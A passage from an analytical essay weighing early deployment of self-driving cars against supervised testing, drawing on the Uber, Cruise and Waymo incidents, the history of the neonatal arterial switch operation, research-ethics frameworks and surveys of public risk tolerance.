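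The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and found that nobody had dealt with it because of Uber's poor safety culture.

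Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, although in under a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. In autumn 2017 the company also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including Cruise, used two people per car.

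Uber's crash record gave little warning of any of this. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

### What a test track could have taught

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and fixed most of these faults. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber removed the braking delay and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

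Most of this could have been learned without a death. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. Uber could have run the same test on its own software in 2017, before the crash.

Even without hindsight, Uber had reason to test how its software would handle a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. Before the crash, its safety drivers had practised on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during testing. Yet the company had not designed its software to expect people to cross like this.

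The driver's inattention was just as predictable. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. In 2017 the NTSB had already partly blamed this problem for a fatal crash in Florida, in which a driver had relied too heavily on a driver-assistance system.

The death changed Uber's priorities. Companies sometimes ignore a known danger until it kills someone, so in that sense harm can lead to improvement. But a regulator could have had the same effect by asking for a safety plan before it allowed the cars on the road. Arizona required no application from developers who kept a person in the car.

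Herzberg's death counts against supervised testing, the usual alternative to early deployment, because it shows that such testing can kill people. But the remedies, a second crew member and a working automatic brake, were a small expense compared with the deaths that a driverless fleet more dangerous than human drivers would cause.

### The robotaxi that drove on

Cruise's crash is closer to the case that the argument for early deployment describes, because the car was in commercial service with no human driver. On 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal and paused in front of a Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car ran her over.

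Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that, to avoid the woman, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise said in its own statement that the collision was unavoidable, but Exponent wrote only that it may have been. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them, and the car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

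The car then made a mistake that Exponent says an attentive person would not have made. The software chose its response to a collision based on where it had last tracked the object it hit. Just before the impact, the relevant sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, to one side of the car, so the software recorded a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact with a person, but it was supposed to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. It stopped when her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

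The Cruise dragging incident is a much better example than Tempe of something that engineers might learn only on the road. A person thrown by another car and lying with one leg raised was probably not on anyone's list of test scenarios. Cruise could still have learned the same thing with a safety driver in the car. The driver might not have prevented the first impact, but would have stopped the car from moving off again and dragging the person, and the car's log would still have shown that it was planning to pull over.

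### What Cruise told its regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. An engineer had posted a message about it at 3:45 that morning. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. The video they showed journalists ended before the Cruise car reached the woman.

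Cruise planned to play the whole video in its meetings with regulators and rely on it instead of explaining what it showed. Nobody mentioned the dragging, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

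Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors paid for the investigation and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department was also investigating. That November, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

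### A programme can end before it improves

Within weeks of the crash, Cruise recalled its cars to correct the collision software, but they never carried passengers without a driver again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The crash was therefore not the only reason Cruise closed, although General Motors would have found it easier to keep funding a company that had a permit and its regulators' trust. Uber sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020, before it had run a driverless service of its own.

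The models of early deployment leave out this possibility. In the earlier example of a fleet that starts out 50% more dangerous than human drivers, deploying it at once avoids 400 deaths in ten years, while testing it first, and improving it half as fast, avoids 281. If a regulator permanently shuts down the deployed fleet just as it reaches parity, the fleet will have caused 42 extra deaths and will never save anyone. A 27% chance of such a shutdown cancels the advantage of deploying early, if a fleet tested first would not run the same risk.

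Kalra's larger fear, that one crash would stop the whole industry, did not come true. Waymo's cars drove more than four times as far without a driver in 2024 as in 2023, partly in the city where Cruise's car had crashed. The backlash fell mainly on Cruise, which had lost its regulators' trust. It might have been much wider if Cruise's car had caused the first collision, or if Waymo's record had been worse.

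### A fault that came back

Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, so the case tests how well a company learns without an injury to prompt it. The cars passed the buses because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. The feature had caused no known trouble before the August 2025 software release. Like Cruise's pull-over, it was a sensible rule applied in the wrong situation.

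Waymo reacted quickly. According to its recall report to NHTSA, its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo had repaired every car within eight weeks of that first case.

Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Axios reports that Waymo refused. Waymo did restrict where its cars could go in 2026 while it had no full repair for the flooding fault.

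In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

Waymo's diagnosis may have been correct but incomplete. In the January incident that the NTSB is investigating, the car passed the bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, and new driving software could not have prevented that. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on different bus light patterns, which suggests that the cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals.

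Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Its cars received 12 in seven weeks the previous autumn, so several school months without one would be unlikely to be luck if the police were still checking as carefully. But a citation requires someone to report the car, so a better test would be the number of violations recorded by bus cameras per bus the cars encountered.

### From a crash to a safer car

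A crash makes a company's later cars safer only if the company reports it honestly, finds the cause, fixes it, and survives long enough to use the fix. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, about 41% of crashes would lead to a safer fleet. Models that reduce risk by a fixed percentage for each year of use implicitly assume that every step succeeds.

Companies have less to fear from being honest with the NTSB about what happened, because the agency does not assign blame and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise, by contrast, was covered by attorney-client privilege. Cruise's board decided to release it, but a judge at California's utilities regulator had already directed the company to file it.

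Outsiders can also check whether a repair worked. Waymo was confident in its repair, but the district's cameras, installed to catch drivers who pass stopped buses, showed that the problem continued. Most kinds of dangerous driving leave no such independent record.

A lesson from a crash spreads to every car in a company's fleet within weeks, but it may never reach another company's cars. If each company has to have its own crash to learn the same lesson, the early harm is multiplied by the number of companies. Any developer can read the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash and test its own software on a person pushing a bicycle. The public version of Exponent's report outlines the error in Cruise's software but leaves out much of how the software detected collisions, to protect confidential business information. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety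 assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them. At the time, 62 developers had permission to test in California, and only 16 had submitted a voluntary assessment to NHTSA.

### What one crash says about the rate

Investigators can identify a fault and how it led to a particular crash, but they can't tell from one crash how dangerous a fleet is. Suppose 30 developers each test their cars for three million miles, and all the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers. Each developer has about a 3% chance of a fatal crash, but there is a better than even chance that at least one of them will have one. A developer that had one would face a long investigation, and its cars would look far more dangerous than the others' even though they were equally safe.

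The woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers would have injured pedestrians in one or two crashes over that distance. Cruise's rate of such crashes could therefore have been anywhere from about 0.01 to 3 times the human rate, even if its streets were no busier than Waymo's. The crash gave regulators good reason to distrust the company, but very little information about whether its cars were worse than human drivers.

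A single crash that reflects well on the car is no better as evidence than one that reflects badly on it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo may well be right about the braking, but other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might already have been driving slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at that time of day, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

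## What medicine learned from operations that were worse at first

Long before developers of self-driving cars, surgeons had to decide whether to accept early deaths for the sake of later gains. A new operation is often more dangerous than the old one while surgeons are learning it, so some patients die who would have survived the old one. One of the best-documented cases is the *arterial switch*, an operation on newborns that became standard even though more of them died at first than with the old operation.

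### Two operations for the same defect

In transposition of the great arteries, the two main vessels leaving the heart are attached to the wrong sides. Blood from the lungs goes straight back to the lungs, and blood from the rest of the body goes back to the body without picking up oxygen. Without surgery, most babies with the defect die in infancy.

The Senning operation, introduced in 1957, and the similar Mustard operation of 1963 redirect blood inside the heart's upper chambers so that oxygen reaches the body. But the right ventricle, which normally pumps only to the lungs, then has to supply the whole body for life. The arterial switch moves the heart's two main arteries to their proper places, so that the stronger left ventricle does this work. It is harder because the surgeon must also move the tiny coronary arteries that feed the heart. According to *Long-Term Results After Senning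 and Mustard Operations for d-Transposition* (2026), surgeons changed to the switch because they feared that the right ventricle would eventually fail and because the redirected channels were causing more and more complications.

*Scientific, ethical, and logistical considerations in introducing a new operation* (Bull, Yates and colleagues, 2000) reports on 325 newborns with the simple form of the defect who came to Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, before, during and after the change from the Senning to the switch. Early deaths rose during the changeover. Later survival was better than with the Senning, as the surgeons had predicted.

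A US-based registry of operations from 1982 to 1991 gives an idea of the size of the trade. Kiener and colleagues, in *Long-Term Survival After Arterial Versus Atrial Switch in d-Transposition*, report the deaths in hospital, and an Emory University thesis, *Long-term Survival for Arterial vs. Atrial Switch in d-Transposition*, adds what happened to the babies who went home:

| | Arterial switch | Senning or Mustard |
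|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 21.6% | 12.9% |
| Survivors alive without a transplant after 20 years | 97.7% | 86.3% |
| All patients, multiplying the two | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The switch's relative risk of death in hospital was therefore about 1.7. If later deaths came at a steady rate, the switch made up for its extra hospital deaths after about 17 years. Measured in years of life instead of lives, it took about 35 years to break even, because a baby who dies at two weeks loses far more years than someone who dies at 19. Kiener and colleagues report a larger survival advantage at 20 years, 82.1% against 76.3%. But if 21.6% of patients died in hospital, no more than 78.4% can be alive, so the survival figures must describe a somewhat different group.

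Another cohort suggests that the first generation gained even less. CTSNet's *Late Survival and Patient-Perceived Health Status of the CHSS Dextro-Transposition* summarises results for 830 newborns operated on at 24 centres between 1985 and 1990. After 30 years, 80% of those who had the arterial switch were alive, compared with 81% for the Mustard and 70% for the Senning. The babies weren't randomly assigned to operations, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the switch seems to have brought its first patients only a modest gain in survival, if any. Later babies gained much more because they had the same long-term prospects and their surgeons had already learned the operation.

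### What the surgeons knew and what they assumed

The surgeons at Great Ormond Street knew their results with the Senning operation well. *To Switch or Not To Switch?* (Rubay, de Leval and Bull, 1988) reviewed 100 babies whom the hospital had treated between 1978 and 1986 with the intention of performing that operation. Twelve died before the operation and four died at it. The death rate among the survivors was then about 0.4% a year.

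On those figures, the case for the switch depended on how quickly surgeons could master it. Surgeons performed the Senning at a later age than the switch, and three of the 12 babies died after their first month while waiting for it. If earlier surgery had saved those three, a switch with a surgical death rate of about 8% would have matched the Senning immediately. At a rate of 20%, the switch would have taken about 36 years to catch up, even if no baby who survived the operation later died of the defect.

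The surgeons had good reason to expect the switch to be dangerous at first, because it was harder than the Senning and they were new to it. They had much less evidence of the benefit, because the first successful switch took place in 1975 and no survivor was more than ten years old in 1985. They had to infer from anatomy, and from signs of trouble in older Senning and Mustard patients, that the right ventricle would wear out and the left would not.

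This inference was better than a general belief that new operations improve. It gave a specific reason for the gain, and Bull and colleagues could later compare a model from 1985 with what happened. But the anatomical argument was already available in the mid-1950s, when surgeons attempted an arterial switch and failed. If they had persisted then because the operation ought to be better in the long run, many babies would probably have died for no gain. The switch operations of the 1980s are easy to remember because they succeeded, so they can't show how often persisting with a worse operation leads to a better one.

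### A run of deaths

Marc de Leval, a surgeon at Great Ormond Street, performed 104 arterial switches on newborns between June 1987 and February 1993. Only one of his first 52 patients died, but seven of the next 16 did. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) reports an attempt to find out why. If his true death rate had been 5%, the chance of seven deaths in 16 operations would have been about six in a million. De Leval and his colleagues chose those 16 operations because the results looked bad, so that figure is too small, but luck is still a very poor explanation for the deaths.

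They also asked how soon he could have known. They used a *cumulative sum chart*, a method related to wartime quality control on production lines. The surgeon chooses an acceptable death rate, here 2%, and an unacceptable one, here 5%. He plots his total deaths against his total operations and compares the plot with two rising lines. With these settings, the alert line starts at 1.46 deaths and the alarm line at 3.11, and both rise by 0.033 for each operation. That slope lies between the two rates, so the plot for a surgeon who loses 2% of his patients falls further below the lines over time, while the plot for one who loses 5% eventually crosses them.

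| Patient who died | Total deaths | Alert line | Alarm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53rd | 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 55th | 3 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 59th | 4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 63rd | 5 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 64th | 6 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 67th | 7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 68th | 8 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The total crossed the alert line at patient 59, when de Leval could have been 80% sure that his death rate had risen above 2%, and the 95% alarm line at patient 64. He had sensed a problem without a chart, and after patients 55 and 64 he visited a hospital with better results, but he did not stop to retrain until patient 68 had died.

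The chart gives an earlier warning if it includes near misses. De Leval and colleagues counted a near miss whenever a baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine after an attempt to take the baby off it. When the chart combined deaths and near misses, with higher limits to match, the alert came at patient 49, before the run of deaths began, and the alarm came at patient 59, before the last four deaths in that run. A developer could chart a fleet's near misses in the same way, alongside the crash limits it sets before a trial.

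A simple chart can mislead if the patients change. A surgeon who starts to accept sicker babies will cross the chart's line without getting worse, just as a fleet's crash rate may rise when it moves into busier streets. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* adjusts for this by estimating each patient's chance of survival. The choice of outcome matters too. Newswise's *very low 30 day mortality can give false sense of complacency* describes a later review of 30 years of switches at Great Ormond Street, which suggested that deaths within 90 days may be more revealing than the usual 30-day count.

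### Experience without improvement

De Leval's results got worse as he gained practice, which does not fit any model in which risk falls steadily. Some babies had coronary arteries that made the operation riskier, but this did not explain the extra deaths in the middle third of his series. One of his attempts to improve may have made things worse. After visiting the other hospital, he followed its surgeons in using the drug phenoxybenzamine less often, and the analysis later suggested that the drug had been protecting his patients. This change appeared to explain about half of the extra risk, and nothing else in the analysis explained the rest.

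When he retrained, he copied every detail of another surgeon's method instead of borrowing parts of it. Only one of his next 36 patients died. De Leval and colleagues conclude that retraining restored his earlier performance. That is likely, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because results usually improve after an exceptionally bad run anyway. If he had gone back to his average over the first 68 operations, he would have had about a 6% chance of doing this well. Near misses also continued, although none of those babies died. Using the chart, he could be 80% sure that his long-run death rate was below 5% only if he reached patient 130 without another death.

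The run of deaths also made it hard to inform parents honestly. Before operating on patient 65, the surgeon could have said that six of his last 64 patients had died, or four of his last ten. Both were true, but the first implies a risk of 9% and the second 40%. De Leval and colleagues suggest giving older cases less weight. If each case counts 10% less than the one after it, the estimated risk is 30%. Anyone who judges a fleet by its lifetime crash rate has the same problem.

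### Bristol

Poor results in children's heart surgery continued for years at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Statisticians working for the Bristol Inquiry found that death rates fell at other hospitals between 1988 and 1995 but apparently not at Bristol. For a group of operations that were mostly arterial switches, the death rate in hospital records from 1991 to March 1995 was 58% in Bristol and 10% at 11 other centres. That is about nine extra deaths, which implies Bristol did only about 19 of these operations.

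The gap was much smaller in the surgeons' own national register, which put the death rate for the same group at 19% in Bristol and 13% elsewhere, over a longer period that began in 1988. Someone who looked only at the register could have thought Bristol was a little behind other hospitals and would catch up.

The operations went on even though the clinicians were not short of data. The Bristol Inquiry lists what they had at the time, including their own logs, the national register, reports by working parties and outside audits. Hospitals that perform more operations tend to lose fewer babies, but statisticians attributed less than a fifth of Bristol's excess deaths among children under one to its smaller number of operations, so lack of practice was not the main cause.

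De Leval acted on his own figures, published them and went to learn from someone better. Patients' safety shouldn't depend on a surgeon being that candid, and the public's safety shouldn't depend on the candor of a developer, who has far more money at stake. Bristol also shows that a learning curve is a weak justification for higher risk once others have learned the operation. By the early 1990s, parents in Bristol could have taken a baby to a hospital where the risk was a fraction of Bristol's, so their children's deaths were not necessary to develop the operation.

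### Learning at less cost to the first patients

After Bristol, the Senate of Surgery, a British professional body, declared that "there should be no learning curve as far as patient safety is concerned". Hasan, Pozzi and Hamilton describe in *New surgical procedures* how surgeons in Newcastle and Liverpool tried to meet this demand when they took up the Ross procedure, which replaces a diseased aortic valve with the patient's own pulmonary valve. Donald Ross, who invented the procedure, lost 23% of his patients in the first year, 18% in the second and 9% over the following decade.

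The surgeons took a course, practised the most difficult step on cadavers and did the first operation with an expert. After that they assisted one another. One of their 21 patients died. That is too few operations to prove that they avoided the learning curve, since a team with a true death rate of 18% would have about a 9% chance of losing at most one patient in 21. But the approach makes sense, and the surgeons recommend that anyone attempting a new procedure at least have an assistant who can perform it.

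This resembles supervised testing, but it is easier to do well in surgery, because the assistant is busy with the operation while a safety driver mostly watches. Developers have the advantage in practising beforehand, because they can crash a simulated car as often as they like. British rules prevented surgeons from practising new operations on animals, and a cadaver can't show whether a patient would survive.

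### Rules for research on people

Surgeons adopted the arterial switch as a treatment, without a trial that randomly assigned babies to one operation or the other. Formal research on people has stricter rules. The best known are the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947; the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, which applies to federally funded research in the United States.

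Researchers who compare two treatments are supposed to be uncertain which is better for the patients, which is called *equipoise*. The switch arguably met this standard, because it carried a higher risk in the first month but might lead to a longer life. A developer who knows that its car has a relative risk of 2 does not have this uncertainty, because the car is worse for the people who cross the road in front of it.

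A learning curve makes equipoise hard to preserve even in surgery. A trial that starts with the first patient is unfair to the new operation, because the surgeons have mastered only the old one. If they wait until they have mastered both, they may already be convinced that the new one is better. McCulloch, Altman and colleagues (2009), in *No surgical innovation without evaluation*, recommend evaluating a new operation in five stages, with a different kind of study at each, and recording results in registries from the start.

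Participants must also give informed consent and be free to withdraw. An independent ethics committee reviews the plan before anyone takes part. Patients in a trial normally receive either the best proven treatment or the one under test, so that nobody loses good care for the sake of research. Researchers must monitor the results and end the experiment if it becomes too dangerous. The Nuremberg Code also rules out experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable people, except perhaps those in which the researchers are also subjects. Early deployment, as its defenders describe it, would be very hard to reconcile with that rule.

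### Technology as an experiment on society

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that introducing a new technology is always an experiment, because some of its effects appear only in use. In van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, he derives 16 conditions for doing this responsibly from the principles of medical research. Four of them deal with limiting harm while people learn:

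- Those responsible monitor the data and the risks, while protecting people's privacy.
- They are able and willing to change the experiment or stop it.
- They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
- They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.

A developer could meet all four conditions by starting with a small fleet on slow streets, publishing its crashes and mileage, and agreeing in advance on when it would stop. The Bristol case shows why the second condition requires willingness as well as ability.

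It is harder to meet van de Poel's condition that an experiment on society be allowed only when there is no other reasonable way to learn about the technology's risks and benefits. Self-driving cars can also be tested under supervision, so a developer would have to show that it could learn nothing more of use from supervised testing.

Instead of individual consent, he requires that people know about the experiment, have some influence on it and be able to withdraw, and that a body with democratic legitimacy approve it. It would be difficult even to identify everyone a new technology might affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. Current practice falls well short of his conditions. Waymo, for example, was free to refuse the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road at school times.

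One of the framework's conditions seems too permissive. Medical codes require the expected benefits of research to justify its risks. Van de Poel drops this requirement because people usually know too little about a new technology to weigh the two, and asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. That may be the best anyone can do when a technology's effects are unknown, but the main danger of a self-driving car is familiar, and engineers can at least estimate its size. A car with a relative risk of 5 might well bring social benefits some day, so this condition would do little to keep it off the road. However, Van de Poel accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of his conditions, and he does not intend them as a checklist.

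Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose something narrower. They observe that even in the worst months of the Covid-19 pandemic, hardly anyone wanted to give an untested vaccine to the whole population and check its safety at the same time. Delay was costing lives then too. They would apply three rules from medical research to robots and AI systems that can injure people:

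1. People should know that they are part of a test and what its risks are, and have a real chance to opt out.
2. A test should not deprive anyone of protection that already exists, which medical researchers call the *standard of care*.
3. Developers should report harmful events, and might agree to halt testing if these pass a set limit.

The second rule is the most useful. Millar and Heppner apply it to the crash in Tempe, where Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, a proven safeguard for people on the street. The rule is easy to check before a test begins, and it would have improved Uber's test without forbidding it.

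It also has a stronger implication, which Millar and Heppner don't draw. The standard of care on a public road could include a reasonably competent driver as well as good brakes, in which case any developer that deploys a car with a relative risk above 1 breaks the rule. Medical guidelines allow researchers to withhold an established treatment if the evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good for the people receiving it, and such a developer can't claim that about its car.

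The first rule is much harder to apply. Passengers can read a warning and take another taxi, but Millar and Heppner do not explain how a pedestrian would opt out.

### Patients and pedestrians

A baby with transposition needs some kind of operation, and the baby who faces the extra risk of the arterial switch may also benefit from it decades later. The parents can ask about the surgeon's results, choose the older procedure or go elsewhere. A pedestrian put at risk by a robotaxi has no comparable need for it and may never ride in one. She can avoid sharing the street with it only by staying at home.

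The difference is smaller than it appears, because a surgeon's early patients also bear risks for the benefit of later ones. The third baby to have the switch from a particular surgeon faced more danger than the hundredth, and didn't benefit from the surgeon's later improvement. Parents who agreed to the operation in the mid-1980s could not have known the risk, since the surgeon didn't know it either. Hasan and colleagues point out that somebody has to be the first patient, and that few people would volunteer.

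Even so, the surgeon could justify the switch by the early patients' own interests. If the forecast was sound, the switch gave each baby a better chance of a long life than the Senning did, or at least a similar one. Contractualists look for this kind of justification to each person, and early deployment cannot be justified this way to an elderly pedestrian. If the surgeons had expected their own patients to do worse over their whole lives, and had offered the switch only because it would help babies born ten years later, hardly anyone would now cite it as a success.

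### Novice drivers

The strongest reply is that driving, unlike medicine, has never required consent from the people it endangers, such as pedestrians. Governments also license new drivers even though they are more dangerous than experienced ones. If a million new drivers each covered 10,000 miles in their first year and were three times as dangerous as the average driver, they would cause about 330 deaths instead of 110 at the current American death rate. A robotaxi fleet with the same relative risk would have to drive ten billion miles in a year to do as much extra harm, far more than any fleet drives now.

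The comparison also favours the fleet because a developer has to go through its dangerous phase only once, provided that its cars improve and that competitors don't each have to repeat it. New beginners start driving every year, so the extra deaths never stop.

But governments know that new drivers improve, because millions of earlier ones have done so. In the terms used for fleets, the improvement of beginners as a group is demonstrated, while a new developer's is at best projected. Beginners are also the only source of experienced human drivers, since each person has to learn separately and eventually practise alone. Nearly everyone who bears the risk from beginners has been one, or has depended on someone who was, so the arrangement is roughly fair over a lifetime. Robotaxis lack this reciprocity, because the pedestrians they put at risk don't go on to run robotaxi companies themselves.

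Governments also accept no more danger from new drivers than they have to. Learners drive with an experienced person beside them and must pass a test before driving alone. Many places then restrict driving at night or with young passengers for the first months. If a teenager could learn just as well in a simulator, or from another year with an instructor that someone else paid for, it would be much harder to defend letting her drive alone while she was three times as dangerous as other drivers.

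The comparison supports one limited kind of early deployment. A car with a relative risk of 1.5 would save lives on trips it took over from beginners with a relative risk of 3, even if it never improved. A developer who relied on this argument would need to show that its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, and at that level of risk, which a robotaxi service that mostly replaces professional taxi drivers could not do.

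## What the public tolerates and what the law requires

Few people object to newly qualified drivers being on the road, but most want a self-driving car to be considerably safer than human drivers before they will accept it. Hardly anyone says they would ride in one that was less safe than a human driver. Under German, European and British rules, a car is also judged by how safe it is when it enters service, while American federal law requires very little before that point.

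### How much safer people want the cars to be

The best-known answer is that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) reached this figure in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* by surveying 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The same share of people accepted both kinds of car only when the self-driving ones caused a quarter to a fifth as many deaths.

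Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, put similar questions to 549 South Koreans and also analysed what the Chinese respondents had said about less serious harm:

| How many times as safe self-driving cars had to be | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Damage to property | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Results from the two countries agree fairly well about deaths, but neither sample was representative, because interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls. In another test, 120 young South Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as other participants had found an ordinary taxi's risk, though it still frightened them more. Liu and colleagues didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so the result suggests that five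 times is enough but doesn't show whether a smaller improvement would be.

Waymo's relative risk of 0.18 for injuries would meet the four-to-five-times standard. Its record on deaths is still too short to tell.

The Tianjin survey also produced a much higher standard, which Liu and colleagues call *broadly acceptable*. Half the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about a hundred times safer than current traffic. Human drivers also fall far short of this kind of standard. Half of the South Korean respondents would readily accept human driving only if it killed no more than about ten people per million each year, but it actually killed 85. South Korea hasn't banned driving, so these answers probably reflect what people would like more than what they will tolerate.

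The questionnaire may have distorted the answers as well. Goodall points out that it gave the American death rate as about a quarter of its true value. Half the respondents wanted a reduction of 90%, not 99%, from the rate they had just read.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. In their first survey, a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people answered on a slider from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents), half of them about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves would have allowed the cars on the road.

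When the same people rated their own driving, the median respondent thought that accidents would fall by 66% if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher demanded more of the car. Most people may really be safer than the mean, because a minority of bad drivers cause a large share of crashes. But that can't explain the result of a second survey, in which 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although only half of all drivers can be safer than the median.

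People also asked more of a machine than of a person with the same record, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In a third study, 1,925 online workers wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Shariff and colleagues told half of these participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentage points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't measurably change. Overrating their own driving is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people want self-driving cars to be so safe.

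Goodall describes a survey by Nees that asked 504 people how safe a self-driving car should be before it is allowed on public streets. Most wanted it to rank between the 95th and 99th percentile of drivers. That standard may be impossible to meet, because many drivers never crash, so a car might have to avoid crashing entirely to match the best 1%.

The threshold depends heavily on the wording. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first survey misread its scale from 0 to 100, which looks like an exam mark, as a rank. British respondents who chose between plain descriptions were much less demanding. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports that in December 2024 a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK compared automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver. About 37% would use a vehicle that was equally safe, 57%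 would use one that was slightly safer, and three-quarters would use one that was much safer.

Other research by the same organisation, DG Cities, seems to show that small gains are enough. According to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, support for widespread use rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if it would cut deaths and serious injuries by 5%. But if the first cars did a tenth of the driving, they would have to halve the risk to achieve a 5% fall across the whole country.

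Attitudes may soften with experience. In a survey of 8,567 Americans by the TBD National Center, people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding in one alone as those who hadn't. Part of that difference must come from nervous people staying out of the cars. When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, 53% said they wouldn't be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

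### Worse now and better later

None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a car that was more dangerous now because it was likely to become safer. In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, respondents could not indicate that they would ride in a car less safe than the average driver, because the slider started at that level of safety.

The closest evidence comes from two survey questions about riding in a less safe car, neither of which mentioned a later benefit. In Suraci's survey, 3.7% of people said they would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. Such a driver is safer than average, so that vehicle might still be safer than the average driver. In Shariff and colleagues' second survey, 19 of 449 people said they would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, and one of 447 said they would ride with a human driver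 that bad. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the 19 may be enthusiasts who would enjoy the ride whatever the car's safety record.

People might be more tolerant if they knew that early use would save lives later, and less tolerant if asked about cars that endangered them as pedestrians, since a passenger can decline the ride. A useful survey would have to give the number of extra deaths, the chance that the cars improve and the likely date of that improvement. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* mentions that people are poor at judging very small risks, so it would be better to give deaths for a whole city than per mile.

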